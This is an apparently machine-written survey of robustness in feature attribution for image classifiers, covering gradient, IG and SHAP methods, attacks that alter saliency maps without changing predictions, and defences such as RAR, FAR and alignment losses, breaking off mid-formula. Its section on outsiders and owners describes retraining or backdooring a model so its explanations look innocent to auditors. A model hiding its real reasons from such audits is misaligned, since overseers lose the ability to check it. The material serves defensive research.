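# Robust optimisation and the trustworthiness of feature attribution

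## Feature attributions, attacks on them, and robust optimisation

A feature attribution assigns each input feature of a machine-learning model a score for how much it mattered to a single prediction. For a model that decides on loans, the features might be income, debts and years in the present job. For a model that classifies photographs, the features are the pixels, and the scores can be drawn over the picture as a heat map, called a saliency map. People use attributions because a deep neural network has too many parameters for anyone to work out from them why it made a prediction. A pathologist may want to know which part of a tissue image led the network to classify it as malignant, and a rejected borrower may want to know what counted against her.

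An imperceptible change to an input can often give it a very different attribution without changing the predicted class. One tool researchers have used to try to prevent this is robust optimisation, which means choosing a model's parameters so that it performs as well as possible in the worst case from a stated set of cases. Ordinary training optimises only average performance.

Stability, resistance and faithfulness are easy to confuse. An attribution is stable if small changes to the input change it only slightly, whatever the cause of those changes. It is resistant if someone deliberately trying to change it cannot, even if they know a great deal about the model. It is faithful if it reflects what the model relies on. A method that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable and resistant, but its scores would give no information about the model.

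### Methods of attribution

The simplest attribution is the input gradient. Write S(x) for the score that a network gives to its predicted class on an input x with features x₁, …, xₙ. The input gradient is the vector of rates at which that score changes as each feature changes:

∇S(x) = (∂S/∂x₁, …, ∂S/∂xₙ)

For a linear model, the gradients ∂S/∂xᵢ are the model's weights, which are the same for every input. A basic saliency map shows the absolute value |∂S/∂xᵢ| at each pixel. In a deep network the gradient differs from one input to the next, and the maps tend to be visually noisy, as Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Explainability*, their tutorial on gradient methods.

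Noise is not the only trouble. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a function of one feature, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so the input gradient gives the feature no credit for an output that the feature alone produced. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and collects gradients along the straight line from x′ to x:

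IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the feature a score of 1, which is the whole change in output. For any function that is differentiable almost everywhere, the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum, which Sundararajan and colleagues report takes 20 to 300 gradient calls.

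The choice of baseline can greatly change an IG attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), IG gives each feature ½. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives (0, 1), since only the second feature changes along the path. Both attributions are correct relative to their baselines, which is why Sarpong and Commey insist that an attribution means little unless one knows the assumptions behind it.

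Grad-CAM and LIME also recur in the literature on robustness. Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, whose layers produce activation maps that record where in an image some pattern occurs. It weights each map of the last convolutional layer by the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then adds the weighted maps together. The result shows which regions mattered, but much more coarsely than a pixel-level map. LIME creates many altered copies of the input, records the model's output on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients serve as the attribution scores. A simple model that approximates a complex one in this way is called a surrogate.

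SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It treats features as players who join a team one at a time, and it scores each feature by the average change in the output when it joins, taken over all possible orders. Computing this exactly takes 2ᵈ evaluations for d features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so a version called KernelSHAP samples combinations of features and estimates the values by weighted regression. The methods also differ in the access they need to the model. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025), a paper on explaining image classifiers, classes Grad-CAM as a white-box tool, because it reads the network's gradients, and LIME as a black-box one. Like LIME, KernelSHAP needs only the model's outputs.

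### Two inputs a hundredth apart

The function f = max(x₁, x₂) shows how an attribution can flip. At the input (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and only x₁ affects it, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.00), the output is still 1.00, but only x₂ affects it, so the gradient is (0, 1). Each feature has changed by only 0.01 and the output has not changed, but all the importance has shifted from x₁ to x₂.

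IG does no better on this example. With the baseline (0, 0), the line to (1.00, 0.99) lies entirely in the region where x₁ is larger, so IG gives (1, 0), and for the other input it gives (0, 1). Shapley values computed from the same baseline hardly change. The first feature alone yields 1.00, the second alone yields 0.99, and both together yield 1.00. Averaging over the two orders gives scores of 0.505 and 0.495, which swap when the inputs swap. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar function, min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3). IG attributes the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley method splits it evenly, and they find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either. How much an explanation can change between nearby inputs therefore depends on the method as well as the model.

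Researchers usually state stability as a Lipschitz condition, which requires a constant L such that ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y, where φ is the attribution. No such L exists for the gradient of the max function. The two inputs above lie about 0.014 apart and their gradients about 1.41 apart, a ratio of 100, and moving the pair closer to the diagonal x₁ = x₂ can make the ratio arbitrarily large. The same problem arises in the many networks that use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, because max(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). A large ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and its gradient jumps at the boundaries between them. In a smooth network the gradient changes quickly instead of jumping, and the rate of this change, the curvature, governs how fragile the attribution is.

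### Comparing two rankings

To report how far an attack has moved an attribution, researchers mostly compare rankings of the features before and after it. Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scored features that are still among the top k afterwards. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of features and asks whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order. With n features and no ties,

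tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (n(n − 1)/2)

so that 1 means identical rankings and −1 means exact reversal. Suppose a loan model's attribution ranks five features as income, debts, savings, age, postcode. Five features make ten pairs.

| Ranking after the attack | Top-3 intersection | Pairs in the opposite order | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| savings, debts, income, age, postcode | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0.4 |
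| debts, income, age, savings, postcode | 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| postcode, income, debts, savings, age | 2 of 3 | 4 | 0.2 |

The measures can differ on which attack did more damage. Reversing the top three features leaves the top-3 intersection perfect but lowers tau to 0.4. Swapping two pairs of neighbours removes a feature from the top three but lowers tau only to 0.6. Moving postcode from last place to first is surely the change that would matter most to a borrower or a regulator, yet it gives the same top-3 intersection as the harmless-looking swaps in the second row.

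Neither measure accounts for the sizes of the scores. In the max example, the Shapley values changed by only 0.01 each, but their order reversed, so the top-1 intersection is zero and tau is −1. An image has tens of thousands of pixels, many with nearly equal scores, so a low overlap may partly reflect small changes that reorder those pixels.

### Attacks that leave the prediction alone

That number comes from Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, the work that started the field. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, a survey, credit it with the first adversarial attack on explanation methods. Ghorbani and colleagues posed the attack as a constrained maximisation. Given an image x with attribution I(x), find the perturbation δ that

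maximises D(I(x), I(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted class for x + δ as for x

D measures how different two attributions are. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so ε limits how visible the tampering can be.

Ghorbani and colleagues solved the problem in small steps. The attack computes the direction in which each pixel should move to increase D, moves every pixel by 0.5 in that direction, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats this 300 times. It keeps the image with the largest D among those that the network still classifies as before. One version of D increases as the scores of the k pixels that originally ranked highest fall. Another increases as the saliency map's centre of mass moves across the image. In ReLU networks, the gradient is constant within each linear piece and gives the attack no slope to follow. They therefore computed the steps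 on a smoothed copy of the network, and the resulting images also disrupted the original network's attributions.

The main experiment used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and SqueezeNet, a small pretrained network. It tested the input gradient, IG and DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a reference activation back through the layers. As a control, the researchers randomly shifted each pixel up or down by ε. At ε = 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, this noise alone reduced the average overlap among the 1,000 highest-scored pixels to less than 30% for all three methods. Both deliberate attacks reduced overlap and Spearman's rank correlation far more than noise did, and the maps already changed significantly at ε = 2. IG was the most robust of the three methods. A further attack tried to move the saliency map's focus to a region the attacker chose. In one photograph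 of a trailer truck, it moved the focus to a cloud above the truck while the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck.

The 30% figure describes the effect of random noise rather than a deliberate attack, so it bears on stability and only indirectly on resistance. Ghorbani and colleagues also observe in an appendix that random noise did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps, though small pockets of importance moved around. Displacement of the centre of mass matched people's impression of change better than overlap did. The noise result is a reason not to read much into individual pixels. The evidence that someone can redirect an explanation comes from the deliberate attacks. Images from CIFAR-10, which are much smaller than those from ImageNet, were harder to attack, as one would expect if having more pixels to change helps the attacker.

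Ghorbani and colleagues think the fragility lies in the network rather than in the attribution methods. A saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one exact input both before and after the attack, just as (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both correct gradients of the max function. Blaming the network favours defences that change how it is trained. However, Baniecki and Biecek describe an open debate over whether to repair the models or the explanation methods, and the Shapley values in the max example suggest that the choice of method can partly reduce the fragility.

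These attacks need the network's gradients, which an outsider may not have. But Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) showed in *EXIAA* that an attacker with access only to an ImageNet classifier's predictions and explanations can disrupt its attributions in a single step. The attack takes an image from the runner-up class and faintly blends its highest-scored pixels into the original.

### Outsiders and owners

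An attacker of this kind is an outsider, who takes the model as it is and alters the input. The owner of a model can mislead in another way, by altering the model. Baniecki and Biecek write the two cases side by side, with f for the model and g for the explanation:

| Manipulator | What changes | What stays nearly the same | What comes out different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | the input, x → x′ | the prediction, f(x) ≈ f(x′) | the explanation, g(f, x) ≠ g(f, x′) |
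| Owner | the model, f → f′ | the predictions, f(x) ≈ f′(x) on all the data | the explanations, g(f, x) ≠ g(f′, x) |

An outside attacker changes one input at a time and has to keep each change small enough to escape notice. A model's owner can leave the inputs unchanged and retrain the model until its explanations look innocent across a whole dataset, while its decisions stay much the same. Checking whether attributions survive small perturbations of the input tests for the outsider's attack, and a model disguised by its owner may easily pass. Some attacks combine both methods. In a backdoor attack, someone prepares the model in advance so that a particular pattern in the input triggers the false explanation.

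### Robust optimisation

Ordinary training picks the parameters θ that make a model's average loss as small as possible, where the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does on an input x with correct label y. Robust optimisation inserts an adversary into the average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the form that most later work on neural networks follows, and they trace its ancestry to the statistician Abraham Wald:

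min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in 𝒮 of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the data, and 𝒮 is the set of perturbations the adversary may use, such as all those that change no pixel by more than ε. In the inner maximisation, the attacker takes the model as fixed and finds the permitted perturbation that does the most harm. In the outer minimisation, the defender chooses the model's parameters to make that harm as small as possible. In practice the defender is whoever trains the model, either its owner or someone the owner employs, so the scheme assumes that the owner wants explanations that don't mislead.

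Adversarial training, the best-known use of the formula, concerns predictions. For each batch of training examples, the program first attacks the current network by projected gradient descent. It moves each input in a fixed number of small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the input back into 𝒮 whenever it leaves. It then updates the parameters so that the network classifies the attacked inputs correctly. An older variant that needs less computation takes one large step instead.

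If the inner maximum is small, no perturbation in 𝒮 can produce a large loss. But the attack finds only an approximate maximum, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high, so they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better. They acknowledge that isolated higher peaks may exist, so surviving this attack is a demanding test of a network but does not prove it robust. Any guarantee would also cover only the perturbations in 𝒮, and a limit on per-pixel changes excludes an adversary who rotates the image or repaints part of it.

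Robust predictions do not guarantee robust attributions. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" whenever max(x₁, x₂) exceeds 0.5. At (1.00, 0.99), an attacker would have to lower both features to 0.5 or below to change the answer, so adversarial training would change almost nothing there. Yet lowering x₁ by 0.01 and raising x₂ by 0.01 moves the gradient of the max from x₁ to x₂. Ghorbani and colleagues found a similar separation in a trained network. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they compared the direction that most changes the attribution with the direction that most changes the prediction score, and concluded that the two kinds of fragility can be orthogonal.

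A defence of attributions therefore needs to maximise a different quantity in the inner problem, one that grows as the attribution changes. The attack of Ghorbani and colleagues already does this by maximising the difference D between two attributions over a bounded set of perturbations. The attack treats the network's parameters as fixed. A defender can add the outer minimisation by training the parameters to keep that worst-case difference small while the network still learns to classify.

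## Robust Attribution Regularization and its successors

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization* (RAR), built such a defence around Integrated Gradients. RAR adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. The penalty is high when a small perturbation of the input can shift a lot of attribution between features, so training pushes the network towards attributions that are hard to manipulate.

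### Attributing a change in the loss

RAR compares a training example x with a perturbed copy, x̃, rather than with a neutral baseline, and attributes the training loss L rather than the class score. The result, IG(x, x̃), divides the change in the loss among the features. By completeness, the shares add up to L(x̃) − L(x), and they are all zero when x̃ equals x.

The objective is

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · max over x̃ in N(x, ε) of s(IG(x, x̃)) ]

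The uncertainty set N(x, ε) contains every input within distance ε of x. The size function s turns the list of scores into a single number, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss.

In a distributional version of the objective, the adversary moves the whole data distribution, with a limit on how far it can move the examples on average. Chen and colleagues proved that a relaxed form of this problem reduces to attacking each example separately, with a penalty on the distance moved. They used only the objective above in their experiments because the two are so similar.

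The penalty uses IG from the original input to the perturbed one, which can differ from the change in the map that a user would see. For the function f = x₁x₂ with the baseline (0, 0), moving the input from (1, 1) to (1, 2) changes the user's map from (½, ½) to (1, 1), so each feature gains ½. IG from (1, 1) to (1, 2) is (0, 1), because only x₂ changes along that path. Both results add up to 1, the change in the output, but they divide it differently between the features. A low penalty is therefore indirect evidence that the user's map is stable.

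### When contributions cancel

Everything depends on the choice of s. Suppose it is a plain sum and λ is 1. The shares sum to L(x̃) − L(x), so the objective for a single example becomes

L(x) + max over x̃ of [L(x̃) − L(x)] = max over x̃ of L(x̃)

This is ordinary adversarial training. Chen and colleagues' Proposition 1 explains why training a network to resist attacks on its predictions also partly protects its explanations. Such training limits how much a perturbation can raise the loss, and that increase is a sum of attributions.

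A small total can still hide large changes. If a perturbation contributes +5 to the loss through one feature and −5 through another, the loss stays where it was and adversarial training has nothing to correct. Adding up the absolute values instead gives 10. This sum is called the 1-norm, written ‖·‖₁, and Chen and colleagues used it in both of the losses they tested:

IG-NORM: L(x) + λ · max over x̃ of ‖IG(x, x̃)‖₁

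IG-SUM-NORM: max over x̃ of [ L(x̃) + β · ‖IG(x, x̃)‖₁ ]

IG-NORM trains the classifier on clean inputs and penalises only the change in attribution. IG-SUM-NORM takes s to be the sum plus β times the 1-norm, which amounts to adversarial training with an extra penalty for contributions that would otherwise cancel in the sum.

In another special case, the RAR penalty becomes the penalty on the size of the loss gradient that Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1992. This happens for a suitable choice of s when the sum that approximates the IG integral has only one point, x itself.

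### Why the problem disappears in a one-layer model

In a one-layer model, the cancellation doesn't matter. Chen and colleagues proved this as Theorem 3 for any model that computes a weighted sum w·x and has a loss of the form g(−y(w·x)), where g is differentiable, convex and never decreasing, and the label y is +1 or −1. If λ is 1 and the attacker may change each feature by up to ε, penalising the 1-norm and penalising the plain sum both give the objective g(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁), so training for robust predictions is the same as training for robust attributions.

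Logistic regression meets the conditions, with the loss ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x))). Take weights w = (2, −1), an input x = (1, 1), the label y = +1 and ε = 0.1. The weighted sum is 2 − 1 = 1 and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.313. The attacker increases the loss most by lowering the first feature, which has a positive weight, and raising the second, which has a negative one. At (0.9, 1.1) the weighted sum is 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7 and the loss is 0.403. IG divides the increase of 0.090 between the features in proportion to how much each lowered the weighted sum. The first lowered it by 0.2 and the second by 0.1, so their attributions are 0.060 and 0.030. Both are positive, so their 1-norm equals their sum, 0.090.

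An attacker could make the contributions partly cancel by lowering both features to 0.9. The weighted sum would then be 0.9 and the loss 0.341, a rise of only 0.028. IG gives the first feature +0.056 and the second −0.028, so the 1-norm is 0.084. This is three times the rise in the loss but still less than the 0.090 of the worst attack on the prediction. Raising the second feature instead would make its contribution positive and increase both the loss and the 1-norm. An attacker can always make such a change in a linear model, because each feature changes the output in the same direction whatever the values of the other features. In a deep network the effect of a feature depends on the others, so the perturbation that changes the attribution most may barely change the loss.

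The theorem also concerns attributions of the loss. Perturbing the input cannot change a linear model's weights, so explaining a logistic regression by its weights requires no defence against such perturbations.

### Attack step and gradient step

Training follows the same routine as adversarial training. For each batch, an attack step uses projected gradient descent to search for the x̃ that maximises the inner term, and a gradient step then updates the parameters to lower the objective at that x̃. Because the penalty is made of gradients, differentiating it requires second derivatives in both steps.

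The attack step took most of the training time because it computes the IG integral many times. Chen and colleagues therefore approximated the integral with only 5 or 10 points in that step, and with 50 in the gradient step. They tried penalty weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and kept the one that gave the best attributional robustness. Training failed to converge if the weight was too large, and the attributions stayed fragile if it was too small.

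### Results on digits and flowers

The experiments used four image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Flower (17 kinds of flower). To test a trained network, Chen and colleagues ran Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k attack against its IG maps three times on each image and kept the most damaging result. On Flower, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. On MNIST, it could change each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white, which people can easily see. Chen and colleagues compared the highest-scored features before and after the attack, using the top 100 on MNIST and the top 1,000 on Flower.

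| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Top-k intersection | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.17% | 0.00% | 46.61% | 0.1758 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.40% | 92.47% | 62.56% | 0.2422 |
| MNIST | IG-NORM | 98.74% | 81.43% | 71.36% | 0.2841 |
| MNIST | IG-SUM-NORM | 98.34% | 88.17% | 72.45% | 0.3111 |
| Flower | Ordinary | 86.76% | 0.00% | 8.12% | 0.4978 |
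| Flower | Adversarial | 83.82% | 41.91% | 55.87% | 0.7784 |
| Flower | IG-NORM | 85.29% | 24.26% | 64.68% | 0.7591 |
| Flower | IG-SUM-NORM | 82.35% | 47.06% | 66.33% | 0.7974 |

The improvement over ordinary training is large, particularly on Flower, where an attacker could replace more than nine tenths of the undefended network's top 1,000 features. Much of that improvement comes from adversarial training, which raises the intersection from 8% to 56% without any attribution penalty. IG-SUM-NORM adds about ten points. This is roughly what Proposition 1 would suggest, since adversarial training already controls the sum of the attributions and the 1-norm adds control over the part that cancels in the sum.

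Chen and colleagues describe their models as "consistently" better than adversarially trained ones in attributional robustness. The top-k intersections bear this out on all four datasets. The rank correlations do so only for IG-SUM-NORM. On Flower, IG-NORM has a lower Kendall's tau than adversarial training, 0.7591 against 0.7784, and the same happens on Fashion-MNIST:

| Training | Kendall's tau on Fashion-MNIST |
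|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4610 |
| Adversarial | 0.6251 |
| IG-NORM | 0.6171 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 0.6747 |

When Chen and colleagues repeated the test with plain input gradients instead of IG, IG-SUM-NORM did better than adversarial training on three datasets but worse on Fashion-MNIST, where its top-k intersection was 54.91% against 58.37%. Training a network to have stable IG maps does not necessarily make its other maps stable.

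Some of the differences are also small given the amount of data. The Flower test set has 136 images, so the gap in robust accuracy between IG-SUM-NORM and adversarial training is seven images. The attribution scores come from even fewer images, because the test leaves out any that the network misclassifies.

### A penalty that stayed large

Chen and colleagues report that the attribution penalty was still large at the end of training, when it should have been small. On MNIST with IG-NORM, the ordinary loss ended at about 1 while the attribution term stayed between 10 and 20, and they give its typical size across their experiments as tens to hundreds. They call this ineffective optimisation and suggest two possible causes. The second derivatives may be numerically unstable in deep networks, or the architectures may be inherently unsuited to robust attributions, so that no reachable parameters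 would satisfy the objective. They found that training became more erratic as networks got deeper, which fits the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

A further experiment of theirs makes the difficulty visible. They trained IG-NORM on MNIST ten times, varying only the number of points in the gradient step's approximation of IG. More points approximate the integral more accurately, so the results should improve or level off. Instead they jumped about:

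| Points in the approximation | Robust accuracy | Top-k intersection | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78.05% | 67.14% | 0.2574 |
| 40 | 73.41% | 64.76% | 0.2733 |
| 50 | 81.43% | 71.36% | 0.2841 |
| 60 | 89.25% | 63.55% | 0.2230 |
| 100 | 89.36% | 59.70% | 0.2210 |

The model trained with the most accurate approximation had the least robust attributions of all ten, worse than those of adversarial training on both measures. The best result came from using 50 points in the approximation, and that model appears in the main MNIST comparison. Choosing the best of ten models by the same score that is then reported makes a method look better than it would on a fresh trial. IG-NORM beats adversarial training on MNIST by about nine points of top-k intersection, but changing the number of points in the approximation moved the result by up to twelve.

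Failure to minimise the penalty properly does not refute the idea behind RAR, because it is little evidence of what would happen if someone succeeded. It does mean that the measured robustness depends partly on luck in training. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a robust attribution is not necessarily correct, a question for a later section.

### Making the gradient resemble the image

RAR's successors still alternated between attack and update but changed what the attack maximises. In *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019) started from the observation that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks tend to look like the image itself. If every image in a neighbourhood resembles its own gradient, and the images resemble one another, then the gradients must also resemble one another.

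The triangle inequality makes this exact. Write g(x) for the input gradient of the correct class. To get from g(x + δ) to g(x), one can go first to the image x + δ, then to the image x, and from there to g(x). The direct distance cannot exceed the length of this detour, so

max over δ of ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ 2 · max over δ of ‖g(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + ε

where ε is the largest permitted size of δ. A network with a small right-hand side has stable gradients. The converse fails, as the logistic regression above shows. Its gradient is (2, −1) everywhere and never changes, yet it looks nothing like the input (1, 1), and the right-hand side comes to almost 5. Resemblance to the image is a sufficient condition for stability, and it rules out many networks that would have been stable anyway.

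Singh and colleagues modified this bound before minimising it, replacing the ordinary distance with the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. They also added a contrast, so that the loss falls when the gradient of the correct class points in nearly the same direction as the image and the gradient of the runner-up class does not. During training, a three-step attack first alters each image to make this alignment as poor as possible. The network then learns to classify the attacked image and restore the alignment.

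On CIFAR-10, the network's top-k intersection after an attack on its IG maps was 92.90%, against 69.00% for adversarial training and 40.25% for ordinary training. Its clean accuracy was higher than the adversarially trained network's (89.84% against 87.32%), but its robust accuracy was lower (37.58% against 44.07%). It was also more robust when the attacker tried to impose a different image's attribution map, with an intersection of 70.64% against 31.81%. This result bears directly on resistance, because someone with something to hide would rather choose the false explanation than cause an arbitrary change.

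The cosine distance seems to have done most of the work. Singh and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several versions of the loss:

| Attribution loss | Top-k intersection |
|---|---|
| Change in the gradient, penalised directly | 74.78% |
| Ordinary distance between gradient and image | 68.41% |
| Cosine distance between gradient and image | 91.25% |
| Cosine distance with the runner-up class as contrast | 92.90% |

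Minimising the bound in its original form did worse than penalising the change in the gradient, and no better than adversarial training. Singh and colleagues think the cosine version succeeds because gradients and images have very different magnitudes, and the network has to reduce that difference to minimise the ordinary distance. The evaluation probably favours the cosine version too. Multiplying every score in a map by the same positive number does not change the ranking, so a loss that ignores magnitude avoids training the network against changes that have no effect on top-k intersection or Kendall's tau.

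The alignment loss does not encourage stable gradients at black pixels, because a black pixel has the value zero and its gradient therefore contributes nothing to the measured alignment. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, say this explains the method's weak results on MNIST, whose images are mostly black. The method reached a top-k intersection of 52% there, the same as adversarial training. Rescaling the pixels so that black became −1 hardly helped, and it introduced a new arbitrary preference for negative gradients in the background.

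### Stable explanations without stable predictions

Ivankay and colleagues set out a general framework for attributional robustness, FAR, in which the designer can choose any smooth attribution method and any smooth measure of the distance between two attribution maps. In its separate form, the network learns to classify clean inputs while the attacker tries only to change the attribution. In its joint form, the attacker tries both to raise the classification loss and to change the attribution. Adversarial training is the joint form without the attribution term, and IG-NORM is the separate form with a particular baseline and distance. The alignment loss of Singh and colleagues also fits the framework. FAR also allows the designer to supply a target map, so someone who knows which features ought to matter could train the explanations towards them.

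For their own methods, Ivankay and colleagues compared the map of the original input with the map of the perturbed one, both measured from a black baseline. This removes the mismatch between RAR's penalty and the map that a user sees. As the distance they took

1 − (r + 1)/2

where r is the Pearson correlation between the two maps. The distance is 0 when the maps rise and fall together perfectly and 1 when they are exactly opposed. What one would like to preserve is the ranking, but a ranking changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so correlation serves as a smooth substitute. They named the separate form AAT and the joint form AdvAAT. Their results on MNIST show how far explanations and predictions can come apart:

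| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Top-k intersection | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 12.1% | 43% | 0.10 |
| Adversarial | 98.9% | 92.7% | 52% | 0.19 |
| AAT | 98.4% | 0.0% | 76% | 0.72 |
| AdvAAT | 98.7% | 77.1% | 77% | 0.73 |

AAT produced a network whose explanations barely changed under attack, but whose predictions an attacker could change every time. This is possible because AAT compares attribution maps by their correlation, which ignores scale. IG scores sum to the change in output, and Singh and colleagues prove that the output cannot change by more than the 1-norm of the change in the map, but a high correlation does not keep that norm small. If the scores (3, 2, 1) shrink to (1.5, 1, 0.5), the correlation is still 1 and the distance is 0, while the output they add up to falls from 6 to 3 and another class may overtake it. The attack used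 in AAT also stops once the predicted class changes, so the network is not trained to resist such changes. Ivankay and colleagues conclude that robust predictions help to make attributions robust, and that the reverse is true only to a limited extent.

With a network like the one AAT produced, an attacker who cannot change the reasons given for a diagnosis can still change the diagnosis itself. AdvAAT guards against both, but its robust accuracy is somewhat lower than that of plain adversarial training. The loss of accuracy was greater on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy fell from 89.9% to 73.7% with AAT and to 72.2% with AdvAAT, and neither matched the rank correlation that Singh and colleagues had reported.

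### Treating important pixels differently

RAR penalises a given change in attribution equally wherever it occurs. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, object that changing the attribution of an important pixel damages an explanation more than making the same change to a negligible one. They also point out that RAR uses attributions only for the correct class and ignores the network's evidence for other classes.

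One of their two penalties weights changes in attribution by the pixel's importance. If a perturbation lowers a pixel's attribution from 0.5 to 0.3, the penalty is the full 0.2. If it raises the attribution from 0.5 to 0.7, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, because the rise only reinforces the original explanation. For a pixel with an attribution of 0.05, the penalty for the same rise of 0.2 is 0.01.

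The other penalty shapes the maps themselves. It turns the scores for a class into shares that add up to 1 across the image, then measures how far these shares are from an even spread. Training makes the map of the correct class as uneven as possible, so that a few pixels stand out, and the map of the runner-up class as even as possible. Sarkar and colleagues justify this by noting that the object in a photograph usually occupies a small and compact part of it. This assumption suits a picture of one flower better than a tissue sample in which the relevant cells are spread throughout. Concentration plausibly helps against ranking attacks, because a pixel that scores far above the rest is harder to displace from the top ranks.

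On MNIST, Sarkar and colleagues reached a top-k intersection of 81.00%, against 72.45% for RAR, and they also scored higher on the other three of RAR's datasets. Either penalty alone gave 77% to 78%, so both contribute. Training took up to 20–25% longer than with RAR. They also asked ten people to pick the map truest to the object. On Flower, the participants chose Sarkar and colleagues' method 70% of the time, RAR 30% of the time and adversarial training never. People prefer maps that outline the object, whether or not the network relied on the outline.

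### The same defence with different scores

The obvious next step would be to line up all these methods and see which is best, but the published figures do not allow it. Adversarial training appears as a point of comparison in nearly every experiment, and its own scores vary enormously from one set of authors to the next. The table gives its top-k intersection, followed by Kendall's tau:

| Dataset | Chen and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | Ivankay and colleagues |
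|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 63%, 0.24 | – | 52%, 0.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 46%, 0.63 | – | 71%, 0.58 |
| GTSRB | 69%, 0.75 | 86%, 0.88 | 72%, 0.64 |
| Flower | 56%, 0.78 | 81%, 0.84 | – |

Singh and colleagues used a much larger network than Chen and colleagues but copied the RAR results from the original paper. Their method scored 79.84% on Flower against 66.33% for RAR, but the larger network probably accounts for most of the gap, since adversarial training on it scored 80.84%. Ivankay and colleagues also copied the RAR figures. In their Fashion-MNIST comparison, RAR has a top-k intersection of 72% and adversarial training, which they ran themselves, has 71%, a difference of one point compared with 26 in the original experiments.

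Sarkar and colleagues list the same RAR scores as Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues describe their scores as averages, while Sarkar and colleagues describe theirs as medians. If both descriptions are accurate, the comparison is between one method's median and another's mean.

Measured robustness also depends on the attack, because a network can look robust when the attack is weak or resembles the one used in training. Chen and colleagues ran their attack for 50 to 100 steps, while Ivankay and colleagues ran theirs for 7 and used the same settings in training and testing. Attacks on ReLU networks also need a smooth approximation of the second derivatives, and Ivankay and colleagues found that the choice of smoothing considerably changed the measured robustness of an MNIST network. At extreme settings, the second derivatives vanished and the attack failed to find good perturbations,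 which would make any network seem robust.

The initial weights can also strongly affect how robust a network's attributions are. Ivankay and colleagues adversarially trained seven MNIST networks, each with a different common scheme for setting the initial weights, and attacked their gradient maps. Six of the networks had a robust accuracy of about 94%, but their top-k intersections ranged from 11% to 40% and their rank correlations from 0.01 to 0.55. With AAT the intersections stayed between 30% and 39%, an advantage that a single comparison would have missed. Many of these methods differ by only a few points in one experiment, and a gap that small could easily come from the initial weights. Ranking the methods reliably would require testing them on the same networks with the same attacks. A later section describes a 2026 comparison that retested RAR and FAR.

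## Reducing the model's curvature

RAR and its successors attack the network at every step of training, which makes them slow and makes their success depend on the quality of the attack. Another approach is to make the model smoother. If the input gradient varies slowly with the input, no small perturbation can change it much, and training does not have to search for the worst perturbation.

The geometric argument for this approach comes from Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, who began with an attack of their own. The attacker chooses a target map hᵗ and uses gradient descent to find an altered image x′ that minimises

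‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

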